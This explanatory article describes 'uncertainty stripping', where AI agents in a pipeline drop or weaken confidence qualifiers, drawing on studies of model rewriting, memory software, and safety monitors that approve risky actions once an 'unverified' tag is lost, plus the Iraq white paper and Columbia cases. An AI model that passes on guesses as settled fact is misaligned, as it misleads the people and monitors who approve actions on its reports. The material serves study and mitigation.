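# Uncertainty stripping in agent pipelines: how confidence qualifiers are lost before human review and how to preserve them

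## What is uncertainty stripping?

Uncertainty stripping is the loss or weakening of a claim's qualifier as the claim passes from one AI agent to the next. A qualifier is a word, number or label that tells a reader how far to trust a claim, such as "probably", "60%" or "unverified". Because the claim itself is still passed on, the person at the end of the chain, often someone who must approve a payment or a contract, may mistake a guess for settled fact.

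An AI agent, here, is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a database. Developers often connect several agents, so that one gathers facts, another analyses them and a third writes up the result. A chain in which each agent uses the output of earlier ones is called an agent pipeline. Agents nearer the start are upstream, and those nearer the end are downstream. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) describes a typical pipeline: a planner proposes an action, a summariser shortens the proposal, a memory module stores a still shorter version, and a safety monitor decides whether to allow the action after reading only the stored version, not the original proposal.

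A handoff is the transfer of a message or result to the next agent or to a person. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, distinguish it from ordinary communication because it passes on responsibility for acting on the information as well as the information itself. The receiving agent starts its own work from what it is given, even if that is a claim without any qualifiers.

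Confidence qualifiers take several forms. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models reword scientific and medical text, lists hedges ("may", "could"), verbs that leave open whether what follows is true ("suggest", "appear") and attributions to a source ("according to"). Agent systems add others, such as a probability in a data field or the "(UNVERIFIED)" tag that Hu placed in front of claims in experiments. A date can also be a qualifier, because a reader in October who learns that a document dates from March can better judge how far to rely on it.

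### The supplier's certificate

In this invented example, a company wants to buy parts from a new supplier, and its rules require the supplier to hold a current safety certificate. Three agents prepare the decision, and a manager makes it.

| Sender | Message | What the message dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | "The supplier's safety certificate is about 60% likely to be still valid. My copy is from March, and the registry did not answer." | Nothing |
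| Analysis agent | "The supplier holds a safety certificate and is compliant." | The 60%, the age of the copy and the failed registry check |
| Drafting agent | "The supplier meets our safety requirements. I recommend signing the contract." | The certificate, which was the whole basis for the claim of compliance |
| Manager | "Approved." | Nothing, because no doubt was left to drop |

Most of the damage happens in the second message. Omitting the certificate from the third causes a less obvious problem, because a manager who felt uneasy would not know what to check. The approval request looks the same as one for a supplier whose certificate somebody confirmed with the registry that morning.

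The claim also changed along the way. The 60% applied to a statement about a document, but by the third message the statement is about the supplier, and the manager approves a contract. Even an agent trying to restore the number would have to work out what it now applies to.

The harm in this story came from missing information, not from an agent lying or making up a document. Hu makes the same point in separating this kind of failure from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. A filter can at least look for planted instructions, but here nothing harmful was added for it to find.

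Shortening a claim counts as stripping only if the reader can no longer tell how far to trust it. The analysis agent's job was to condense, and managers do not want a log of every failed lookup, but "Probably compliant, but the registry check failed" would have been short enough. In Hu's audit of memory notes, the literal "unverified" marker disappeared from 60% of the notes that Mistral-7B compressed for storage, but the meaning disappeared from only 36%. In the other notes that lost the marker, different wording kept at least part of the warning. A program that searches for missing words will therefore overcount cases of stripping.

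### Truth, calibration and preserved certainty

Uncertainty stripping is easily confused with other AI errors, such as stating a falsehood. If a system reports that a certificate is valid when it is not, the report is false, and someone could confirm this by checking the registry.

The other is poor calibration. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often such claims are true, so nobody can judge it from a single claim. An agent that attaches "60%" to a hundred claims is well calibrated if about sixty of them are true.

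Stripping concerns expressed certainty, which is how sure a text sounds, whether or not the claim is true. The comparison is between two texts. Belem and colleagues keep expressed certainty apart from both truth and calibration, and they write the change as a difference. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

δ = c(rewritten text) − c(source text)

A positive δ means the rewritten text sounds more certain than its source, a negative δ means it sounds less certain, and zero means the certainty is unchanged. An auditor could therefore detect the stripping in the supplier case by comparing the first two messages, without contacting the registry.

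The quantity is less precise than the formula makes it look. Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge which of two texts conveyed more certainty, and the judges often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It is easy to tell that "is compliant" conveys more certainty than "about 60% likely", but it is probably harder to rank "suggests" against "indicates".

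In practice, these properties can vary independently. If the certificate turns out to be valid, the analysis agent's sentence was true, but the agent still stripped the uncertainty. Or suppose the research agent is badly calibrated, so that only a third of the claims it rates at 60% prove true, and every later agent copies the 60% faithfully. No agent has stripped any uncertainty, but the manager still receives a wrong confidence estimate, which better handoffs would not fix.

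Stripping can also occur when every agent's work is sound. The research agent accurately reported how strong its evidence was. Suppose the analysis agent then had to fill in a form whose only options were "compliant" and "non-compliant". At 60%, "compliant" is the more likely answer, and the fault lies with the form, which has no place to record uncertainty. The drafting agent then correctly applied company policy to a supplier that its input described as compliant. Someone who graded each agent separately could pass all of them.

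Asking the last agent how confident it is does not solve the problem either. *Lost in Communication*, a paper on uncertainty in multi-agent systems, describes an experiment in which a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator relays the reply. The researchers applied four standard measures of model uncertainty to both agents, across three openly available models. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content stayed fixed. In the supplier case, the drafting agent could be entirely confident that a compliant supplier merits a signature, but that confidence is unrelated to whether the certificate has expired.

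### Forms of loss

The simplest form of uncertainty stripping is deleting the qualifier from a claim. One of the radiology reports in the study by Belem and colleagues gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses, as a possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. The language model Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased the report and attributed the space to the disease outright. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found the same thing in software that stores "facts" from conversations for agents to use later. The memory product mem0 turned a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into the unqualified record "Alice's clearance is admin".

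Kwon then tested how such a deletion affects the agent that reads the note. In the test, Alice's true clearance was "viewer", the lowest level. When the note said without qualification that she was an admin, each of the five models wrongly granted 81% of the access requests. When it read "Alice is probably an admin", the rate fell to between zero and 40%, depending on the model. Kwon built these scenarios by hand, and the 81% reflects the mix of requests in them, so the figures do not estimate how often real systems fail.

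Weakening is harder to spot because some caution remains. In the supplier case, the analysis agent might have written "the certificate is reportedly valid". Hu counts a handoff as weakened when it replaces the statement that nobody has verified the claim with only an attribution or a soft request to confirm. One of the safety monitors in Hu's experiments, the open model Qwen2.5-14B, approved risky actions at a rate of 0.16 when the claim of authorisation was labelled "UNVERIFIED" and 0.87 when it was labelled "requester-reported". Kwon likewise found that most models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion. A human or machine reader can easily mistake an attribution for an endorsement.

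A qualifier can also be kept word for word but separated from the claim it qualifies. Hu gives an example of a summary that stated that an action "is authorized and within policy" and then, in a separate sentence, "Verification not available." The reader has to work out what the second sentence refers to. In a long report on the supplier, the equivalent would be "the supplier is compliant" on the first page and "some registry queries failed" in a closing note on methods.

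Some evidence suggests that the qualifier's position matters. Hu replaced a weak summariser in a test pipeline with a better one, and the share of handoffs that kept the wording about verification rose from 59% to 98%. The monitors still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions, such as paying a $9,800 invoice that had no purchase order. They had approved at most 4% when the original tag was intact beside the claim. The pipeline also changed the length and tone of the notes, so separating the tag from the claim may not explain the whole difference.

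The last form is replacement, in which a stronger expression, sometimes a verb, takes the qualifier's place. Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and two of them, from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families, used verbs such as "discovered" where the source was more tentative. An agent does the same when it writes "research confirmed the certificate" although the research only found an old copy.

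The replacement can also be a generic statement, meaning a present-tense generalisation with no "some", "most" or "in this sample" to limit it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined whether summaries by ten language models kept the limits that scientists had put on their conclusions. It tracked tense because a result in the past tense refers to a particular sample, while the same result in the present tense extends to the present. This is how "The certificate was valid in March" becomes "the supplier is certified". The study also tracked the step from describing a result to recommending an action, which the drafting agent took when it recommended signing. Generic statements are not always mistakes, as the study notes, but they are when the source does not support the wider claim.

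A single message can show several of these forms at once. If the claim disappears together with its qualifier, the downstream agent has lost information but has nothing to over-trust, and Hu puts such handoffs in a separate category. Dropping a qualifier that expresses confidence also fits the definition of stripping. For example, an agent that drops "confirmed with the registry today" makes a solid claim look weaker than it is. This usually leads to an unnecessary check, whereas losing a doubt can lead someone to sign the wrong contract.

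### Names in use

Researchers have not settled on one name for this problem, and "confidence laundering" has at least three meanings. Kelly (2025), in *The Epistemic Suite*, a proposed method for examining what language models claim to know, used it for "inflating uncertainty into unwarranted certainty", which can happen in a single chatbot's answer. Shi and colleagues apply it to handoffs, where a shaky upstream decision arrives as a tidy object, such as a database query or a completed form field, and the next agent treats it as reliable because it is tidy. They argue that the interfaces between agents pass on decisions without the doubt behind them. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, means the trust that an audience places in weak statistical work because an AI has presented it with regression tables and confidence intervals. This can happen even if nobody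 attached a qualifier to the work.

*Lost in Communication* uses "vanishing uncertainty" for a signal of doubt that weakens as it passes between agents. The term covers measured signals as well as words. Hu's narrower term, "verification-status laundering", describes cases where the claim that someone authorised an action survives, but the fact that nobody verified it is lost, weakened or separated from the claim. Kwon's "manufactured confidence" refers to memory software rewriting a tentative remark as a firm, dated fact.

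Unlike the other terms, "semantic laundering" can apply even when the text loses no words. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use it for cases where a system accepts a poorly supported claim as an observation because it arrived through a trusted channel, without new evidence or sound inference. In one of their examples, a second language model acting as "validator" replies that an analysis is correct, and the system marks the claim as validated although neither model has looked at anything new. If the company's software had filed the research agent's message under "registry results", that would probably count as semantic laundering too, even with "about 60% likely" left in the message.

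## What happened when human organisations passed estimates up a chain?

March and Simon's *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958) described this problem in human organisations and called it uncertainty absorption. It happens when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient can still check whether the message contradicts itself or other messages, but can no longer judge whether the evidence supports it, and so has to trust the sender or ignore the message.

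March and Simon thought organisations needed this. Evidence is often too bulky or technical for everyone to read, and the people closest to it usually understand it best. Departments also need to act on the same assumptions. If purchasing and production each made their own sales forecast, one might prepare for 10,000 orders and the other for 6,000, so the firm adopts an official forecast that both treat as fact.

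The arrangement gives power to whoever draws the inference, because people later in the chain cannot easily dispute it. In the supplier case, the manager has the authority to decide, but the analysis agent largely determined the decision when it wrote "is compliant".

Absorption is broader than stripping, because an agent can absorb the evidence and still keep the qualifier, as when it reports "about 60% likely to be valid" without giving its reasons. In the two cases below, much of the qualifier was lost too.

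### The Iraq white paper

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. They also published an unclassified version, known as the white paper, which the Bush administration cited in arguing for war. In a July 2004 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two and concluded that removing the caveats from the public version had "misrepresented their judgments to the public". The Los Angeles Times printed passages from both versions in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

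| Classified estimate | Public white paper | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | A judgement became a fact |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin" and two other agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including mustard, sarin" and the same two | "We assess" disappeared, and "probably" now covered only the list of agents |
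| "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", Saddam "probably" had 100 to 500 metric tons | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agent" | The admission of thin evidence disappeared |
| Iraq could deliver biological weapons by bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, then "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" | A new threat appeared |

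A search for missing hedges would not have flagged the third row, because both versions contain "probably". Readers of the white paper could still tell that the stockpile figure was an estimate, but not that the agencies had little to base it on. The white paper also left out a footnote in which the Air Force's intelligence director disputed the judgement that Iraq was probably developing drones to deliver biological weapons. His agency was mainly responsible for analysing that technology.

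Officials told the committee's staff that they had removed "we judge" and "we assess" "purely for stylistic reasons". They expected the public to read the white paper as the view of the whole government, so "we" no longer seemed right for an intelligence document. If that is true, an editor can turn a judgement into a fact through a change of style, without meaning to exaggerate. The committee's vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, pointed out that the changes all made the threat look greater, which one would not expect from stylistic editing alone. The added "probably" in the second row is a small exception.

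The white paper, however, came only partly from the estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials later merged the white paper they had been preparing with declassified parts of the estimate. Some of the white paper's flat sentences may therefore never have had qualifiers.

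Copying the classified estimate faithfully would not have corrected its errors either, because the committee found that its main judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. According to Kerr's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (2004), the committee also faulted the agencies for not adequately explaining the uncertainties to policymakers, even though the estimate contained many caveats.

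### The Columbia briefing

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. Foam insulation had struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. During the flight, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces the slides, transcripts, logs and emails, so a reader can follow the estimate almost hour by hour.

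The engineers used a mathematical tool called Crater, which predicted that the foam would go all the way through the shuttle's protective tiles. They discounted the result, partly because Crater usually predicted too much damage, although nobody had confirmed that for debris of this size. One of their slides had the reassuring title "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", but the qualifier was in its last line, "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". This meant that the foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, though later analysis put the figure at 400. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

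The engineers gave their 40-minute briefing at 7 a.m. on 24 January and stressed that they did not know exactly where the foam had hit. They concluded that the analysis, despite its limits, had not shown a danger to the flight. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager who had received the briefing, summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides.

McCormack mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had struck and at what angle. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would mean replacing tiles. He agreed and added that nobody had yet seen a safety problem. She restated the result as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission". The 8:59 a.m. entry in an engineering log read "Bottom line is that there appears to be no safety of flight issue". The official minutes omitted the foam strike.

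The claim had lost its caveats and also changed in meaning, from "our analysis did not show a danger" to "there is no danger". Those are equivalent only if the analysis would have found a danger that existed. Crater was a poor tool for finding one, and managers had turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the wing.

In this case, the recipient stripped out much of the uncertainty. Before McCormack spoke, another official had told the meeting that the crew had heard there were "no concerns", and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board detected on the tapes a "rush" by the chair towards a conclusion she already held. Better wording from McCormack might not have stopped her from dropping the uncertainty in her next sentence.

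Because the Mission Management Team had found no safety issue, a senior NASA official accepted an offer of military imaging on 29 January but only at low priority, and nobody took the pictures.

Lost qualifiers do not fully explain the disaster. The engineers agreed on 27 January that there was no safety-of-flight issue, so even a perfect summary would have contained the wrong answer. The board also blamed schedule pressure, a weak safety organisation and years in which foam strikes had done no serious harm. But it thought a stated range of uncertainty would have helped managers understand the risk. That would probably also have strengthened the case for pictures.

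### Exaggeration in health news

Iraq and Columbia are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often claims become stronger in ordinary work. Research on health news gives a better idea. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 resulting news stories with the journal articles behind them. It rated causal claims on a seven-level scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "increases cancer risk".

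| Exaggeration beyond the journal article | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, after an exaggerated release | News stories that had it, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from correlational data | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger conclusion about humans from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration therefore entered before journalists saw the text, in press releases that scientists usually approve. The odds of an exaggerated causal claim in the news were about 20 times higher when the press release contained one (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 51). This is a correlation, and press officers and journalists may have independently made the same mistake about some articles. The articles were also an imperfect baseline, because some probably contained exaggeration already.

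A second study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), examined whether caveats carry over from press releases to news stories. It pooled 534 releases from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet* with the university releases. Only about one release in seven had a caveat. When a release had one, 46% to 47% of the news stories did too, compared with 8.5% to 10% when it had none. So journalists do repeat caveats, but more than half of the stories based on releases with caveats dropped them in a single handoff. Releases with caveats got no less coverage, contrary to what press officers tend to fear.

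In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether adding a caveat changes the news, using a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They suggested headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence for some releases, a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect for others, and both or neither for the rest. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories from the groups assigned better-matched claims and 52% from the other groups, a small but statistically significant difference. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories from the groups assigned them and 10% from the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

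The trial was a weak test, because press offices rejected many of the suggestions and often wrote cautious releases unprompted. Adams and colleagues also grouped the releases by what they finally contained, though this comparison was no longer randomised. When a release included a statement about cause and effect, 20% of news stories included one too, and the other four out of five left it out. No story included one when the release did not.

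### Fixed words for probability

Intelligence agencies tried to stop readers from misunderstanding words such as "likely". Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, helped write a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

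Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* proposed a fixed scale. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12; and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take about 10. Two lower steps covered "probably not" and "almost certainly not". Many of Kent's colleagues disliked attaching numbers to words, and the scale did not become a common standard in his time.

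Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, sets standards for US intelligence analysis. Its 2015 revision includes a seven-step scale of likelihood terms, in which "likely" means 55% to 80%. The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement, and analysts may not combine the two in one sentence. For the supplier's certificate, the likelihood is 60% and the confidence is low, because the only evidence is a copy from March. Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. The copy's date is information, but the belief that nobody has revoked the certificate since then is an assumption.

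Different organisations give the same word different ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 60% to 90% for "likely" at NATO, 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 66% to 100% at the UN's climate panel. A 60% chance is "likely" under Directive 203 and barely "likely" for NATO, but it falls below the other two ranges. Kent would have called it "about even". An agent that keeps the word but drops the number may pass on a different estimate.

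In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers understand the directive's words as intended. They showed sentences from intelligence reports to 924 members of the public and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. The score was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, divided by the total span of both. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, when the directive says 5% to 20%, scores 10/19, or 53%.

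With words alone, the average score was 32%. Putting the official range in brackets after the word raised it to 66%. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, did not substantially improve the score. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the same data, describes a similar experiment with NATO's scale and 1,202 people, in which ranges without any words also scored higher than words alone.

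These experiments support putting the number beside the claim. They tested only whether people understood an intact sentence, not whether a second writer would keep the number or whether anyone would make a better decision. Numbers alone would not have fixed the Iraq white paper's sentence on the chemical stockpile, which already had a rough range but lacked the statement that the evidence was thin. Directive 203's separate confidence statement is meant to supply that information, but it helps only if the next writer copies it.

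### Differences between people and agents

The basic mechanism is the same in human organisations and AI agent pipelines. A person or agent has to condense the evidence, the recipient cannot check the result, and a reasonable edit can remove the doubt. The experiment with brackets also fits Hu's finding that AI safety monitors approved far fewer risky actions when the "unverified" tag was next to the claim, although people and language models may respond to position for different reasons.

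People can also notice a lost qualifier after the handoff. On Sunday 26 January Rodney Rocha, the Debris Assessment Team's co-chair, wrote to managers that "the message of open work was not clearly given" to Ham two days earlier. McCormack corrected Ham's impression at the next meeting. In the supplier case, the research agent has finished its task and never receives the approval request, so it cannot point out a lost qualifier unless a developer adds a step for it to review the final text.

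A human author can also explain later what a sentence meant. An agent's working context, the text it had when it wrote, may be gone by then, and asking the same model again produces a new explanation instead of a memory. People do not always remember either. When the Senate committee asked who had inserted the words about the US homeland, neither George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, nor the official who had overseen the estimate knew. A developer who saves every message between agents could at least find the step where a phrase first appeared.

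Some human causes have no obvious counterpart in software. Rocha wrote a strongly worded email about the need for pictures but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Encouraging dissent might help an engineer in that position, but it probably would not help a program that shortens messages. But software can reject any message that lacks a required confidence field, whereas the press offices in the trial by Adams and colleagues turned down 45 of the 111 statements about cause and effect that the researchers proposed.

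Agents are also much easier to experiment on than human organisations. A developer can run the same handoff a thousand times with and without a qualifier, whereas nobody can repeat the meeting of 24 January with the size of the foam stated first.

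## How often do language models change the certainty of a text?

Language models often change how certain a text sounds, but the measured rate depends on the task, the model and how small a change counts. When Belem and colleagues asked five models to reword single sentences, between 12.5% and 75.3% of the results differed from the source in how certain they sounded. The highest rates came from rewriting science as news. Counting only clear changes reduced the rates for that task to between 4.3% and 15.6%.

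In most experiments on this question, one model rewrites one text. That resembles a single handoff, such as when the analysis agent condensed the research agent's message about the supplier.

### Certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues call their measure certainty distortion. It is the share of rewritten texts whose expressed certainty differs from that of the source, and it has an upward and a downward part. With δ, as before, for the change in certainty from source to rewritten text:

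certainty distortion = share of texts with δ ≠ 0

upward distortion = share of texts with δ > 0

downward distortion = share of texts with δ < 0

If a model rewrites 100 sentences, making 30 more certain and 15 less certain, its certainty distortion is 45%, and it raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it.

A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewritten sentence with its source, without being told which was which, and rated whether either was clearly or slightly more certain than the other. It compared every pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory answers counted as no change. The main results count slight and clear changes equally.

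The source texts were 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased both kinds, rewrote the scientific findings for *The New York Times*, and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients. The table gives the certainty distortion for each task, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

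| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% | 47% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% | 49% |

The instructions may explain some of the differences between tasks. The prompt for paraphrasing science told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, but copying is the easiest way to keep a hedge. The plain-language prompt told them to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. Four of the five models changed certainty less often on that task than when they paraphrased X-ray sentences.

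The same judge flagged a change in certainty in 23.9% of news sentences that people had written about the same scientific findings, a lower rate than for any of the five models. This is only a rough comparison, because those writers may have had more context and different aims. The rates also depend on the judge. An older, specialised classifier flagged 28.7% to 41.8% of the models' news rewrites and only 6% to 13% of their X-ray paraphrases.

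The stricter count is probably more relevant to the supplier's certificate than the 75% figure, because going from "about 60% likely" to "is compliant" is a clear change. But the experiment did not include messages of that kind.

### More certain or less certain?

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both science and X-ray sentences. The other two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science sentences. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 more often lowered it.

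Some of this tendency to raise certainty could arise because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than weaker. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the least certain quarter of the source sentences with the most certain quarter. Among the science sentences, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain ones, while the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. If room to change were the only cause, the two rates should have been about equal.

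This also means that a model's average rate understates the risk to a tentative claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made even the most certain scientific sentences sound more certain about 20% of the time. In one, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our findings demonstrate" and a "long-lasting impact" to "a significant and enduring effect".

Shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain, presumably because dropping hedges shortens a text, but shortening explains only part of the increase in certainty. Among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of cases.

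Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, matching each claim in the output to its source to compare their certainty. Models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences. These figures are less reliable than those from the sentence test because nobody has checked the matching method against human judgements as thoroughly.

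### Repeated rewriting

Belem and colleagues imitated a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, then compared every version with the original. On scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first round. On X-ray sentences, the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed nearly flat for all five models.

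One sentence about an X-ray began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). A later version read "may be present", and a still later one "are present". A checker that compared each version only with the previous one might accept the first change as harmless rewording. Comparing each version with the original would make the overall shift from "could be" to "are" easier to see.

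The X-ray sentences had about three times as many uncertainty words per 100 words as the scientific ones (4.84 against 1.54). They may have kept changing because they had more hedges left to lose after the first round. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two sets of sentences differed in many other ways.

A five-agent pipeline would not necessarily reach 40%, because its agents usually do different jobs and may run on different models, whereas here one model repeated the same job.

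### Larger models

Most of the five models are small and cheap, so Belem and colleagues also ran larger versions of three of them on two of the tasks. In the table, "changed" is the total certainty distortion, and "raised" is the part that increased certainty.

| Model | News, changed | News, raised | X-ray paraphrase, changed | X-ray paraphrase, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44% | 23% | 26% | 21% |
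| GPT-5.4 mini | 40% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 29% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 40% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 49% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 19% | 16% |

Larger Claude models did better on news, but hardly better on X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of about as many news sentences as the smallest model in its family, but it lowered certainty in 31% and raised it in only 15%. A developer who switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.4 for this task would probably see fewer overstated claims, but still many with altered certainty.

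These tests ran from March to May 2026, and the rates do not apply to models released since. Even within one family, a larger model sometimes did better on one task but not on another, so developers would need to test the model they use on the kind of message it will handle.

### Diagnoses in clinical notes

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) followed individual diagnoses from a source document into a rewritten one. The benchmark has 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program extracted 9,184 pairs of a cue and a target from these documents. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia".

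Each cue belongs to one of five levels: firmly denied ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may represent"), beyond what the evidence can settle ("unclear"), or mentioned only as something to check ("rule out").

Three models each turned every document into a short handoff summary for the clinician taking over the patient's care and a plain-language version for the patient. They wrote each text once with a basic prompt and once with a guarded prompt, which included the instruction "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

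| Model and job | Same level, basic prompt | Same level, guarded prompt | Made definite, basic prompt | Made definite, guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
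| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |

With the basic prompt, the models preserved the level of certainty in less than half of the pairs and turned about two in five into definite statements. About 4% to 6% shifted less far towards certainty, and about 1% to 2% gained hedging. The patient versions were worse than the summaries, although patients are less able to check a diagnosis.

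These percentages cover only the targets that still appeared in the output. With the basic prompt, the models left out between 45% and 67% of the original targets. Some omission is normal in a summary, but it adds to the loss of certainty levels. In its patient versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept about 33% of the targets and preserved the certainty level for 34% of those, so only about one in nine of the original targets appeared with its certainty level intact.

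The figures for definite statements need some caution. More than a third of the pairs (3,233) are firm denials, and Du and colleagues do not break the rewriting results down by level. Some of the statements "made definite" may therefore have lost a "no" instead of a "possibly", which would be a different and possibly worse error. Du and colleagues also do not explain how they determined the level of each diagnosis in the rewritten text. If they searched for the same list of cues, they could have missed a patient-friendly hedge such as "the doctors aren't sure". Two of the researchers checked a sample of 891 extracted pairs and judged about 82% correct, so the starting labels contain errors too.

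BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, barely detected the changes in certainty. Its scores stayed between 82% and 86% in every condition, even where the models had kept only a third of the certainty levels.

The models probably understood the cues they failed to preserve. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts and asked it to identify the level of certainty, it was right 78% of the time. It was best at firm denials and worst at "possible", which it had to distinguish from the neighbouring levels. The extracts were shorter and the levels were equally represented, so the 78% is not directly comparable with the table. Still, it suggests that a model can recognise a qualifier and then leave it out when doing another task.

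### Claims that cover too much

A claim can also become too broad while keeping its hedge, for example when "probably valid in March" becomes "probably certified". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, measured this broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten models.

A conclusion counted as broad if it was a generic statement, used the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When language models summarised all 100 after a simple request, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion was 89 for Llama 3.3 (70B), 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 for Claude 2, an older model.

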